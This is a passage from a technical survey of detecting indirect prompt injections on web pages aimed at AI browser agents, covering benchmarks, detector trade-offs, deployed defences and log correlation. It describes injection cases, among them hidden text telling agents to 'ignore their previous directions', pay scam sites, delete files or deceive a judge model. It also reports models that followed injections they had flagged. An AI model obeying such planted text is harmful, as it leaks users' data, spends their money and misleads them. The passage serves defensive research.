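Most of the disruptive injections (8,469) are meant to make an AI system output rubbish, such as random numbers. Only 157, or 1 per cent of the 15,387 injections, contain commands that could damage a system, for example by deleting files or database tables. Unit 42's figure for data destruction is 14.2 per cent, but the two categories don't match exactly, and Unit 42's percentage may be based on few cases.

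The six counts add up to 20,249, but this total counts some injections more than once because an injection can have several labels. The largest overlap is between the disruptive and protective labels. The collection covers 2,042 hosts, so if 1,864 had disruptive injections and 1,795 had protective ones, at least 1,617 had both. In many cases, both labels probably belong to the same text. For example, a site owner may try to keep AI systems away from personal data by telling them to print one word forever, which is a disruptive way to protect the data.

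### When one side's defence is the other's attack

Khodayari and colleagues list disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap, which makes the division doubtful. Their study and Unit 42's both found a page telling AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 traced it to an article about accessibility settings. Whoever wrote the instruction may have been joking, protesting or trying to make scraping more expensive, and it's impossible to tell which from the wording alone.

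Some protective texts are more elaborate. A job advert tells AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT" and asks human readers to ignore the rule. Another text asks the reader to send a request to a certain web address, including the reader's model name and the sum of 9,728 and 57,948. An ordinary crawler is unlikely to do this, so a request containing 67,676 indicates that an LLM read the page and followed the instruction.

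The employer has a fair reason to ask which applications came from bots. The applicant who sent the agent would see the same sentence as sabotage, particularly if it led to a rejection. The text with the sum is even harder for a detector to judge, because attackers also steal data by having it sent to an outside address. An instruction to send a password would do far more harm than one to send a model's name, but the two take much the same form.

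Good motives don't make every method acceptable. Unit 42 describes a page that tells scrapers to stop and includes commands to delete the file system and crash the machine. Unit 42 rates ordinary anti-scraping as low severity but this case as critical. That seems right, since the commands could run on the machine of someone who only wanted a summary.

A detector can handle these disputes better if it records purpose, method and likely harm separately and leaves the response to the operator's policy. Operators could then respond differently to the same text without classifying the page's owner as an attacker. A company that collects training data could treat "Do not train on this content" as information about the owner's wishes, rather than as a command to its model, and exclude the page. An assistant summarising the page for a reader could ignore the notice because it isn't training anything.

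Site owners use prompts partly because LLM agents do not consistently respect robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Khodayari and colleagues call for machine-readable, enforceable ways to state access preferences. Such a standard would make detection easier, because owners with ordinary requests would have less reason to write them as commands to a model.

### False claims, and attacks on the judge

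Intent analysis looks for an attempt to direct the AI system, so it has little to detect when a page simply makes a false claim. If a shop's page falsely claims that its headphones run for 90 hours and won an award, an assistant may recommend them because it accepts the claims as true. The page contains no instruction, the text fits its surroundings, and it seems to help a user looking for headphones. The detector would have to check the claims to find the problem.

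The betting site whose footer recommended it as the only trusted source is close to this boundary. Without that recommendation, the site's false claim to be official could still mislead an assistant.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* argues that classifiers that inspect an agent's inputs usually miss fully developed attacks, and that recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It cites an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

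An LLM judge can also be manipulated by the hostile text, because it must read the text to judge it. An attacker can address the judge directly and claim that the passage is an approved test or that the security team has already cleared it. The scam advert for military glasses used much the same approach, since the AI system it targeted was itself a judge.

In tests by Kang and colleagues, the separate LLM judge did much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, it reduced the success rate of standard template attacks from 46.8 to 25.9 per cent. For injections that another LLM kept rewriting, the rate fell only from 72.3 to 65.9 per cent. Stronger judges may do better, since this one used the same fairly small model as the agent it protected. Kang and colleagues were also testing the judge as a rival to their own method.

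A developer can at least limit what an injection can make the judge model do. If the model has no tools and the software accepts only answers from a fixed list, an injection can cause a wrong verdict but can't make the model send an email. The wrong verdict may still let the passage through to an agent that can send emails.

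## Detectors inside the browser and how they perform in tests

A detector inside the browser has to judge each page while the user waits, often many times in one task, whereas a crawler can take a minute over a page and leave doubtful cases to a person. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) note in *BrowseSafe* that a complex task can take an agent dozens or even hundreds of steps, and that every step that brings in outside content needs a check. In their tests, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds a page, so 100 checks would add at least 38 minutes to a task if the agent waited for each one. A model they had trained for the job took less than a second a page.

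A detector inside the browser can use the agent's view of the page and the user's request, and the software can stop the agent's next action. However, none of the three main benchmarks for these detectors includes the user's request in the detector's input, so their results don't show how much knowing the request would help.

### From the page to the verdict

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a coffee grinder is easy to clean, and the agent opens a forum thread about it. In the design that Zhang and colleagues describe, the check has six steps:

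1. The agent's model calls a tool that reads the page. The developer has marked this tool as a source of untrusted content, so the software sends its output to the detector. A tool that only does arithmetic carries no such mark.
2. The software removes any summaries or notes that an AI model has added to the output, and keeps the raw page.
3. It splits a long page into chunks.
4. A classifier examines all the chunks at once, while the agent's model plans its next step.
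5. If the classifier flags any chunk, the software treats the whole page as malicious.
6. It replaces the page with a short notice, so that the agent can change course and inform the user.

The second step matters because an AI-written summary may omit the injection or have been influenced by it. The classifier should also receive the page in the same form as the agent does, so an agent that works from screenshots needs a detector that can read images.

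Splitting the page keeps the check fast, but it can cut an injection in two. Overlapping the chunks reduces this risk but requires more computation. Neither method helps if an attack combines text in the footer with code at the top of the page, a case that Zhang and colleagues leave to future research.

Flagging the page whenever one chunk looks malicious also multiplies false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 9.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^10) of flagging a harmless page of ten chunks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, make the same calculation for a group of detectors that wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of harmless comments and issue reports. Their pages averaged 6.7 such passages, which gives a page-level false positive rate of about 15.5 per cent. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain pages,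 so the true rate may be lower.

Running the classifier at the same time as the agent's model saves time, but the model reads the page before the verdict arrives. This is safe only if the software holds back the model's actions until the verdict. It should also hold back the answer, because a manipulated summary does harm as soon as the user reads it. Running the classifier first keeps any injection it detects away from the model. If the check takes a fifth of a second, most users would hardly notice the delay.

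The notice in the last step has to explain that the software blocked the page, because an agent that receives only an error may treat it as a tool failure and try the same page again. Zhang and colleagues leave all details of the malicious text out of the notice, since these could still mislead the agent or help the attacker improve the injection. For borderline pages, they propose a second check by a slower reasoning model. If the page passes, the software can still check the agent's next tool call more strictly. They expect this to help but have not measured it.

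### Three sets of test data

WAInjectBench tests detectors on single passages and images. Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious passages and 2,022 malicious images from attacks other researchers had published, and matched them with 2,707 harmless passages and 948 harmless images of similar kinds.

BrowseSafe uses whole pages, which Zhang and colleagues made by taking text from real websites, removing personal details and building new HTML around it. They added harmless elements that resemble places where attackers hide text, such as comments, hidden form fields and labels for screen readers. They also put attacks in about half of the 14,719 pages. The test set has 3,680 pages.

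*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one page containing an injection and a copy without it. A detector therefore can't succeed just by learning which kinds of site attackers prefer. A deployed browser agent came across 83 per cent of the injections on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of each injection and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy.

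To collect these injections, the researchers first selected candidates using the agent's own classifier and a list of 25 text patterns. Three LLMs then judged each candidate twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. The benchmark probably overstates recall on real attacks because it excludes any that the early filters missed or the LLMs did not recognise. GPT-5.5, one of the three LLMs that voted, was also one of the detectors tested.

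The agent's classifier, a detector already in use, had flagged about 603,000 pages, but only 58,036 candidates from both sources combined passed the vote. The vote therefore confirmed at most about one in ten of the classifier's flags.

Perplexity employs most of the people who wrote BrowseSafe and BrowseSafe++, and its own detector scores highest in both papers. The BrowseSafe model and data are public, so others can check that result.

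### Which injections detectors catch

Liu and colleagues' results allow a comparison between text and pictures because they tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on both. In one test, GPT-4o ran as PromptArmor, the separate LLM judge that Kang and colleagues also tested, and received the malicious passage as text. In another, it received a screenshot of the page. The table gives its recall for each kind of attack, with some kinds combined.

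| Attack | Reading the passage | Looking at the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Form field that collects personal details, with an explicit instruction | 92% | 78% |
| The same, without an explicit instruction | 0% | Not tested |
| Forum posts and issue reports | 61% | 93% |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages suited to the page | 87% | 94% |
| Pop-ups with extra text around the instruction | 1% | 75% |
| Product pictures altered to produce a malicious caption | 13% | 0% |
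| Tiny changes to the page's pixels | No text to read | 0% |

The false positive rate was very low, at 0.1 per cent for passages and 0.2 per cent for images, but GPT-4o found only 28 per cent of the malicious passages. It found none of the 390 passages without an explicit instruction and missed nearly all of the 216 pop-up texts, in which other wording surrounded the instruction. It found 71 per cent of the remaining 385 passages.

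The screenshots helped detect attacks that visibly changed the page, such as pop-ups, but not changes too small for a person to notice. A detector that examined both the text and the screenshot would catch more attacks than one that examined only one of them, but an altered product picture with no instruction in its caption would still get past GPT-4o on both checks.

Adding more text detectors helped much less. Liu and colleagues combined PromptArmor with four other detectors and counted a passage as malicious if any of the five flagged it. Recall rose from 28 to 31 per cent, while the false positive rate rose from 0.1 to 1.7 per cent. The detectors made different mistakes on harmless text but tended to miss the same attacks.

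Wording also made a clear difference in BrowseSafe. Zhang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless pages correctly cleared. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. Across all the models tested, average balanced accuracy was 84.9 per cent for attacks with familiar commands, 77.1 per cent for those phrased as office procedure and 74.6 per cent for those written to blend in. Among attack types, those in languages other than English were the hardest to detect, at 76.0 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for attempts to extract the developer's instructions.

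The paper includes an extreme example of this blending, a sentence telling readers that a company collects its customer service updates at an email address whose domain imitates the company's own. Zhang and colleagues label it an attack because an agent might send data there. But the sentence doesn't address an AI system, so a detector that first checks whom the text addresses would probably clear it. Some of the misses in these tests therefore come from disagreement about what counts as an injection.

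The models detected attacks in comments, hidden form fields and similar places more easily than attacks written into visible paragraphs. BrowseSafe's own detector had a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent for comments but 86 per cent for rewritten paragraphs. Meta's PromptGuard-2, a very small classifier, did no better than chance on the paragraphs. These classifiers are therefore strongest on injections that a visibility test would also find, and help less with the visible ones it would miss.

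### Recall against false alarms

BrowseSafe's results also show that some detectors flag pages much more readily than others. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22% | Under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 66% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79% | 5.8% |
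| Sonnet 4.5, largest reasoning setting | 80% | 5.5% |
| Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 87% | 27% |
| BrowseSafe | 84% | 1.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 gave no verdict on 669 of the 3,680 pages, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. BrowseSafe's advantage comes largely from training on pages built like the test pages. When the researchers left certain hiding places for injections out of the training data and tested the model on them, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. Testing on new websites caused no such fall. An attacker may therefore gain more by hiding an injection in an unfamiliar place on the page than by setting up an unfamiliar site.

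The models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked under a written policy that Zhang and colleagues published with the results. Under this policy, the classifier is to prefer the verdict "safe" for legitimate web content unless malicious intent is clear. This should reduce false alarms, since ordinary pages are full of commands such as "click here" and "enter your email". However, it also lets doubtful cases pass, including the attacks that blend in best.

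Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability that a page is malicious, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed attack. Blocking the page is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missed attack is 50 times as harmful, the software should block any page with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being malicious. The published policy suits an assistant that only summarises. For an agent with access to a bank account, it lets through too many suspicious pages, and the classifier can't adjust because the policy doesn't include what the agent can do.

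A written preference is also an unreliable way to control a model. In BrowseSafe++, Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave the same policy to newer and older models, and Haiku 4.5 still flagged about two-thirds of the harmless pages. A trained classifier that produces a score is easier to adjust, because the developer can change the threshold for flagging a page. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, had a recall of 94 per cent and a false positive rate of 7.4 per cent on one representation of the pages. At a stricter threshold, the false positive rate fell to 0.9 per cent and recall to about 84 per cent. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold to give a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but say that a system with a milder response than blocking could accept 5 or even 10 per cent in return for much better recall.

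### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some false alarms occur because a detector has learned the vocabulary of attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject. The researchers found words that are much more common in known injections than in ordinary requests, and removed unsuitable ones. They then had LLMs write harmless sentences containing these trigger words, so every flag in the test is a false alarm. The test has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

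*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how several general safety classifiers did on NotInject. Granite wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 flagged no sentences with one trigger word, but among those with three, Qwen3Guard flagged 4 and Llama Guard 4 flagged 3. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing.

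The counts are small, so Granite's true rate for three triggers could be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. A perfect score is also weak evidence by itself, because a detector that never flags anything would get one. The test inputs are single sentences, whereas a web page may contain dozens of trigger words.

BrowseSafe applies the same idea to whole pages by including harmless elements. The models' average balanced accuracy fell from 90.2 per cent on pages without these elements to 81.2 per cent on pages with three, and adding more made little difference. Since most real pages have comments, hidden fields and labels, the lower figure is the better guide to real performance. The drop also casts doubt on high scores from tests that use only clean text as harmless examples.

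### The same injection in different views

BrowseSafe++ presents each page as HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and links), a structured snapshot and a screenshot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to ensure that every injection appeared in all four views, so that differences in the scores would come from the detector and not from text lost in conversion. They don't explain how the 246 injections in HTML comments passed this check, even though browsers don't display comments and a screenshot wouldn't show them.

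The table gives the recall of each detector followed by its false positive rate, with recall calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% / 25.3% | 98% / 21.0% | 99% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
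| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 66.9% | 94% / 68.7% | 98% / 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 1.4% | 16% / 6.5% | 14% / 4.7% |

Even the newest general models in this test traded missed attacks against false alarms. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the injections but flagged about one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer harmless pages but missed at least a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard avoided most of this trade-off with only 0.8 billion parameters, though it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. It took between 0.08 and 0.21 seconds a page and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

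BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate was about five times as high on Markdown as on HTML, so a developer can't assume that an error rate measured on one view holds for another. Moving to Markdown also reduced recall by 14 to 16 percentage points for three kinds of attack, including those that give the model a new role, but by only 4 points for commands to ignore previous instructions. The general models received at most 40,000 characters of Markdown, a limit that may have cut off some injections near the end of long pages.

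A single model also caught different attacks in different views. The small model GPT-OSS 20B found 74 per cent of the attacks in its best view, and 88 per cent when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. The paper doesn't give the false positive rate for this combination, but it must be at least 35 per cent, the highest rate in any one of those views.

Screenshots were harder for most of the general models. The image version of BrowseSafe-Guard found 93 per cent of the injections and wrongly flagged 6.1 per cent of harmless pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 83 per cent but wrongly flagged 28 per cent. GPT-5.4 nano found 90 per cent on snapshots but only 25 per cent on screenshots. This seems to contradict WAInjectBench, where pictures often made detection easier. The likely reason is that many attacks in WAInjectBench added a pop-up or a form, whereas most injections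 in BrowseSafe++ are in paragraphs, user posts, shared documents and emails, where a model has to read small text in the screenshot to find them.

The collection covers twelve types of site, from news articles and forums to checkout pages, but about 89 per cent of the injections are in English. In 24 per cent of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because an English injection is on a page in another language. That mismatch could help a detector. The paper doesn't break down its detection scores by language or type of site, so it is unclear whether a detector works equally well on a Russian forum and an English news page.

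### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested fifteen of the models in BrowseSafe++ as agents. They gave each model a task on the attacked pages, told it to finish without asking for confirmation, and had another model judge whether it had followed any part of the injection. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged the injection and followed it on 20 per cent of pages, Opus 5.5 on 16 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6 per cent.

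This is a good argument for making detection a separate step. A model that can recognise an attack when asked may not do so during a task. A second call to the same model would have caught about three-quarters of these failures, but it would also have added that model's false alarms.

The researchers measured this drawback by placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector checked each page before the agent read it and replaced any flagged page with a notice. On 1,024 tasks with injections in their original wording, the detector reduced the number of attacks that achieved their full goal by 27, from 41 to 14. On the same tasks with clean pages, the agent completed 68 fewer tasks with the detector, 934 instead of 1,002.

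These numbers aren't enough to judge whether the detector was worth having, because one stolen password can do more harm than 68 failed searches. But the test had as many attacked pages as clean ones, and on the real web clean pages would far outnumber attacked ones. A developer could recover some of the lost tasks by setting a stricter limit for flagging pages, or by asking the user about a flagged page instead of blocking it.

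### What browser makers deploy

Companies that sell AI assistants combine detectors with limits on what the assistant may do, which apply even when a page looks harmless.

Google's Chrome combines a detector, its page classifier, with fixed limits, its rules on unrelated frames. Gavish describes a similar division in Workspace, Google's office software, where Gemini reads emails and documents. The fixed limits in Workspace include requiring user confirmation, sanitizing URLs and restricting which tools Gemini may use in sequence. A central policy system controls these limits, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, for example to block a particular text pattern, which is faster than retraining a detector.

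Workspace's detectors include machine-learning classifiers and LLM-based defences. Google retrains the classifiers on synthetic variants of new attacks and rewrites the instructions for the LLM-based defences. It also trains Gemini to ignore commands in the data it reads. Gavish says this has lowered the success rate of attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

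Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic also use several layers of defence. They cite the companies' 2025 system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results. It also prevents live connections after tool calls, which makes it harder for an injection to send data out. Anthropic combines training with detecting and responding to injections.

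Perplexity scans raw pages with BrowseSafe before the agent can use them. The company also restricts tool permissions by default and asks users to confirm sensitive actions, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*. Perplexity calls BrowseSafe "one layer in a broader defence approach".

### The 99 per cent objection

In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the few that still work and a single success can leak the user's private data. He was commenting on Google DeepMind's account of how it tests its defences, which made him worry that the company was aiming to build a better filter.

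If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of passing the filter, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.99^n. This reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 95 per cent after about 300, and an attacker can publish 300 versions of a sentence with almost no effort.

In the post that Willison quotes, Google responds that no single defence will solve the problem and that filters should be combined with monitoring, automated attack tests and ordinary security engineering. An injection that passes the filter still succeeds only if the model follows it. In BrowseSafe++, injections in their original wording succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. If a filter missed 1 per cent of attacks and the model followed 4 per cent of those, 1 attempt in 2,500 would succeed.

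This calculation again assumes that the layers fail independently, which there is little reason to believe. The five text detectors in WAInjectBench missed largely the same attacks, and wording that gets past a classifier may well work on the agent's model too. Published detectors have also performed worse against attackers who adapt to them. Willison agrees that a perfect defence is unlikely, but doubts that heuristic defences are enough for anyone to deploy such systems responsibly. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly considers even very small failure rates unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software.

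The objection is strongest when the attacker is determined and the agent has broad powers. But many injections on the web are copies of old templates that their authors never revise, and a 99 per cent filter would remove nearly all of them. The reply is most convincing when the other layers limit what the agent can do, because a rule that stops it from sending email after it reads a stranger's page works against any wording. A dishonest recommendation involves no action to stop, so defending against it depends mostly on detection and the model's own resistance, but an occasional failure there does the user much less harm.

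## Connecting a suspicious page with other records

If a detector can't classify a page confidently, it can check other records for evidence. An archive may have a copy of the page from last year, another site may use the same payment address, and an agent's logs record what the agent did after reading the page. Correlation means joining such records on a key, which is a value they share.

| Key | What it joins | Main weakness |
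|---|---|---|
| Domain | A page with the site's other pages and its past | Many unrelated people may publish on one domain |
| Text template | Similar injections on different sites | People copy one another's wording |
| Payment address | Scam pages with one another and with payments | A scammer can use a new address for each site |
| Session number | A user's request with the pages an agent read and its actions | Some logs don't record it |
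| Time | Any two logs | Unrelated events often happen together |

A key is stronger if its value is rare. Two sites are very unlikely to have the same cryptocurrency address by accident, whereas hundreds of sites use the same few injection templates.

### How long the text has been there

The Internet Archive copies that Khodayari and colleagues checked also show how quickly a list of infected addresses goes out of date. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of the 9,681 Common Crawl pages with an injection in October 2025 that a list of each age would have missed.

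| Age of the copy | Pages with a copy | Copies with an injection | Missed by a list of this age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) | 7–11% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) | 23–29% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) | 34–41% |

The lower figure in each range leaves out pages without an archived copy. The higher figure includes them on the assumption that none had an injection yet, which is plausible for pages that did not exist at the time.

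A crawler that scans once a year would therefore have an incomplete list for much of the year, even if its detector found everything. Scanning every three months would limit the gap to about a tenth. The crawler also has to revisit the pages already on its list. To save work, it could store a fingerprint of each page's text and run the detector again only when the fingerprint changes.

A page's history can also help to interpret its text. If a sentence addressed to AI systems is the only change to a ten-year-old page, somebody may have broken into the site. But an old instruction isn't necessarily safe, since an agent that reads it for the first time today can still follow it.

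### Whether the site or a contributor wrote it

Before blocking a whole domain, a detector's operator should find out who wrote the text. Site operators were the source of 79.9 per cent of injections, and these appeared on 92.2 per cent of affected hosts. Third-party material, such as job adverts, carried injections on 12 per cent of hosts, and comments did so on 4 per cent. The host shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some hosts had more than one source.

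These figures suggest that the owner is usually responsible, so blocking a domain may usually be fair. The injections are very unevenly distributed, though, and one host had 2,180 of them, or 14 per cent of the collection. Khodayari and colleagues think this concentration fits large platforms that publish other people's material, such as job sites and marketplaces. Blocking such a host would remove many injections, but it could also cut users off from thousands of ordinary adverts. Blocking the individual addresses, or all the pages from one advertiser, would be better.

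Even when the owner wrote the text, blocking the domain may be too severe, for example if the text only asks AI companies not to train on the page.

A crawler can often identify the author of the text by comparing pages from the same site. If the text is in the footer of every page, the operator probably put it there. A seller is more likely the source if the text appears only in that seller's listings. However, the study's three categories don't cover hacked sites, and text that an intruder added to the footer would look like the operator's own.

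Knowing who owns a site can change how we interpret its text. Sewani describes a hidden notice that says the copyright owner forbids AI systems from answering questions about the page, and tells them to write a poem about corn instead. He treats this as an attacker's false claim. But the domain looks like a personal site, and if its owner wrote both the page and the notice, they may hold the copyright and sincerely object.

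A site's popularity is weaker evidence. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. But job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had higher rates even among some of the popular sites, so a site's popularity doesn't justify skipping the scan of a job advert.

### Linking one site to another

If two sites contain the same injection, one person may run both, or one owner may have copied the other. Sewani interprets the templates shared among the injections he found as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues, who had a far larger collection with much more repetition, say their data do not show coordination. Their caution seems right, because anyone can copy an injection from a blog post.

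A payment link is better evidence, since the money has to reach somebody. Sewani's ten pages include one with a PayPal link and one with a Stripe link, and a crawler could search its archive for either. If a second site has the same link, its owner is probably working with the first site's owner or has been hacked by the same person.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* shows how an investigation can move from one site to others. The web security vendor describes two campaigns in which attackers filled their pages with search terms to rank higher in search results, so that an agent looking for help might find them. Mascellino (2026) covered both campaigns on 6 July in a news report with the same title.

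The first campaign used a page disguised as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. Its JSON-LD contained a claim that fixing a missing-licence error required a $3 developer key, along with a Stripe link. Text placed 9,999 pixels off the screen repeated the instruction for AI agents. The page also had code to send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet address and then display a fake key.

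The investigators followed a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to the account that owned it. The account had ten repositories, each paired with a different website, including the library page. The other nine sites had names suggesting subjects such as restaurant bookings, travel permits, running shoes and image rights. According to SC Media, these sites were also designed to make agents pay small sums, for example to settle a copyright dispute. The shared account linked sites that would have been hard to connect by comparing their domain names.

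An account can also mislead, because anyone can publish a repository that links to an innocent site. Links from the same account are a good reason to examine the other sites, but blocking a site is justified only if it contains an injection. Finding the same wallet address on several of the sites would strengthen the connection.

The wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested, so they are not evidence that any agent paid. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the address before. Amit Banker, who directs security research at the company, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a company should add up payments by recipient across all its users, so that it can notice when, for example, 200 agents each pay $3 to the same unknown recipient in a week.

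Zscaler tested the page with an agent that could browse and pay, using no real money and setting no spending limit. Four of the 26 models made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and two versions of Meta's Llama, with 70 and 90 billion parameters. This shows that the page can deceive some models, but not that the hidden text deceived them. The visible text included the same payment request, addressed to human developers, and Zscaler did not test a version without the hidden instructions, so the visible scam alone could have led a model to pay.

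### The false DeBank site

The second campaign used the domain debank.auction to imitate DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text contained instructions for AI systems to ignore their previous directions, rank the site first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and avoid the word "Auction". The JSON-LD listed the real site, debank.com, as the publisher.

For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the agent which addresses were trusted for DeBank. It supplied three different sets of pages:

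| Pages supplied | Models that accepted the false site |
|---|---|
| The false site and the real one | None of 26 |
| The false site and other web sources, without the real one | GPT-5.4 |
| The false site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The last two conditions had one error each, so the test can't show which models are safer. It does suggest that an independent record of the real site helps. *SIEVE* (2025) describes the same dependence as a limit of its defence, which can't verify that outside content is genuine without an authenticated version or independent evidence.

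The false site's JSON-LD listed debank.com as the page's publisher, but the page was on a different domain. A detector could easily check this claim by visiting debank.com and looking for any mention of the other domain. Some companies use several domains, so a missing mention would not prove fraud, but it would be reason enough to keep an agent from entering a password on the suspicious site.

Zscaler lists no GitHub repository for the DeBank site. Both campaigns used hidden text, JSON-LD and search terms, but these techniques are too common to show that the same people ran both.

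### One session in three logs

The agent's actions can provide evidence that the page lacks. In the following made-up session, a user asks for a summary and the agent then tries to make a payment.

| Time | Log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Browser | Session 41: user asks for a summary of docs.example/guide |
| 10:02:13 | Browser | Session 41: page loads, with pay.example/k7 in its text |
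| 10:02:15 | Tool calls | Session 41: agent reads the page |
| 10:02:24 | Tool calls | Session 41, process 8812: agent asks to pay $3 at pay.example/k7 |
| 10:02:25 | Network | Process 8812: connection to pay.example |

Together, these records show that the user asked only for a summary and that the agent took the payment address from the page. None of them is alarming by itself, because documentation pages often contain payment links and some users want their agents to buy things.

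The session number links browser records to tool-call records. The network log doesn't have a session number, but it has the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. The tool-call record has both numbers, so it connects the network record to the session. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so the times of the records must also be consistent.

A detection rule for such sessions could look like this:

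```
for each tool call that pays, sends data or deletes something:
    request = what the user has asked for in this session
    target  = the address, account or file the call acts on
    pages   = the web pages the agent has read in this session

    if request covers this kind of action and names target:
        allow the call
    else if request does not cover this kind of action
            and target appears in pages:
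        stop the call and raise an alarm
    else:
        ask the user to confirm
```

In session 41, the request for a summary doesn't cover payments, and the target appears in the page, so the software stops the call. If the user had asked the agent to buy a licence without saying where, the software would ask for confirmation. The rule doesn't depend on how the text is worded or whether it was hidden. But it has to run before the tool call, because the payment may already have gone through by the time of the network record at 10:02:25.

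*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a similar signal: a sensitive value that comes from an untrusted page and that the user never mentioned. A classifier and a list of permitted patterns settle most cases, and an LLM judges the rest, which made up 3.1 per cent of decisions on the system's own benchmark. Using the LLM so rarely limits the cost and gives a page fewer chances to manipulate it.

The hardest part of the rule to program is deciding what a request covers. The system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) decides this from the user's prompt and the list of tools alone, so that nothing on a web page can influence the answer. It then builds one graph of what the user authorised and another of what the agent did, and looks for differences. It can detect calls to unauthorised tools and calls to permitted tools whose input came from the wrong source.

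Searching the pages for the target can fail in two ways, both of which *AGATE* (2026) found when analysing the failures of its own defence. It can miss the target because agents rewrite values. For example, a page might give an account number in two halves that the agent joins, and an exact search for the full number would find nothing. The search can also match a harmless page, because agents reuse page content for good reasons. A user who asks for a table at a restaurant expects the agent to take the booking address from the restaurant's page.

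### Systems that record what agents do

An agent that can run commands may make one tool call to run a script, and the script may read files and open connections without those actions appearing in the tool-call log. The detector needs records from the operating system to cover these actions.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, collect them with eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight copies the agent's messages to and from its LLM before encryption or after decryption, and records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. It then joins the two streams in three ways:

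1. It follows the family tree of processes, so that a program started by the agent's script still counts as the agent's.
2. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the LLM.
3. It matches file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the system records.

A second LLM reads the joined records and judges whether the actions fit the agent's stated goal. In the one injection test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second LLM gave a high attack score. This is a good demonstration, but one attack is too few to estimate recall, and Zheng and colleagues report no false positive rate.

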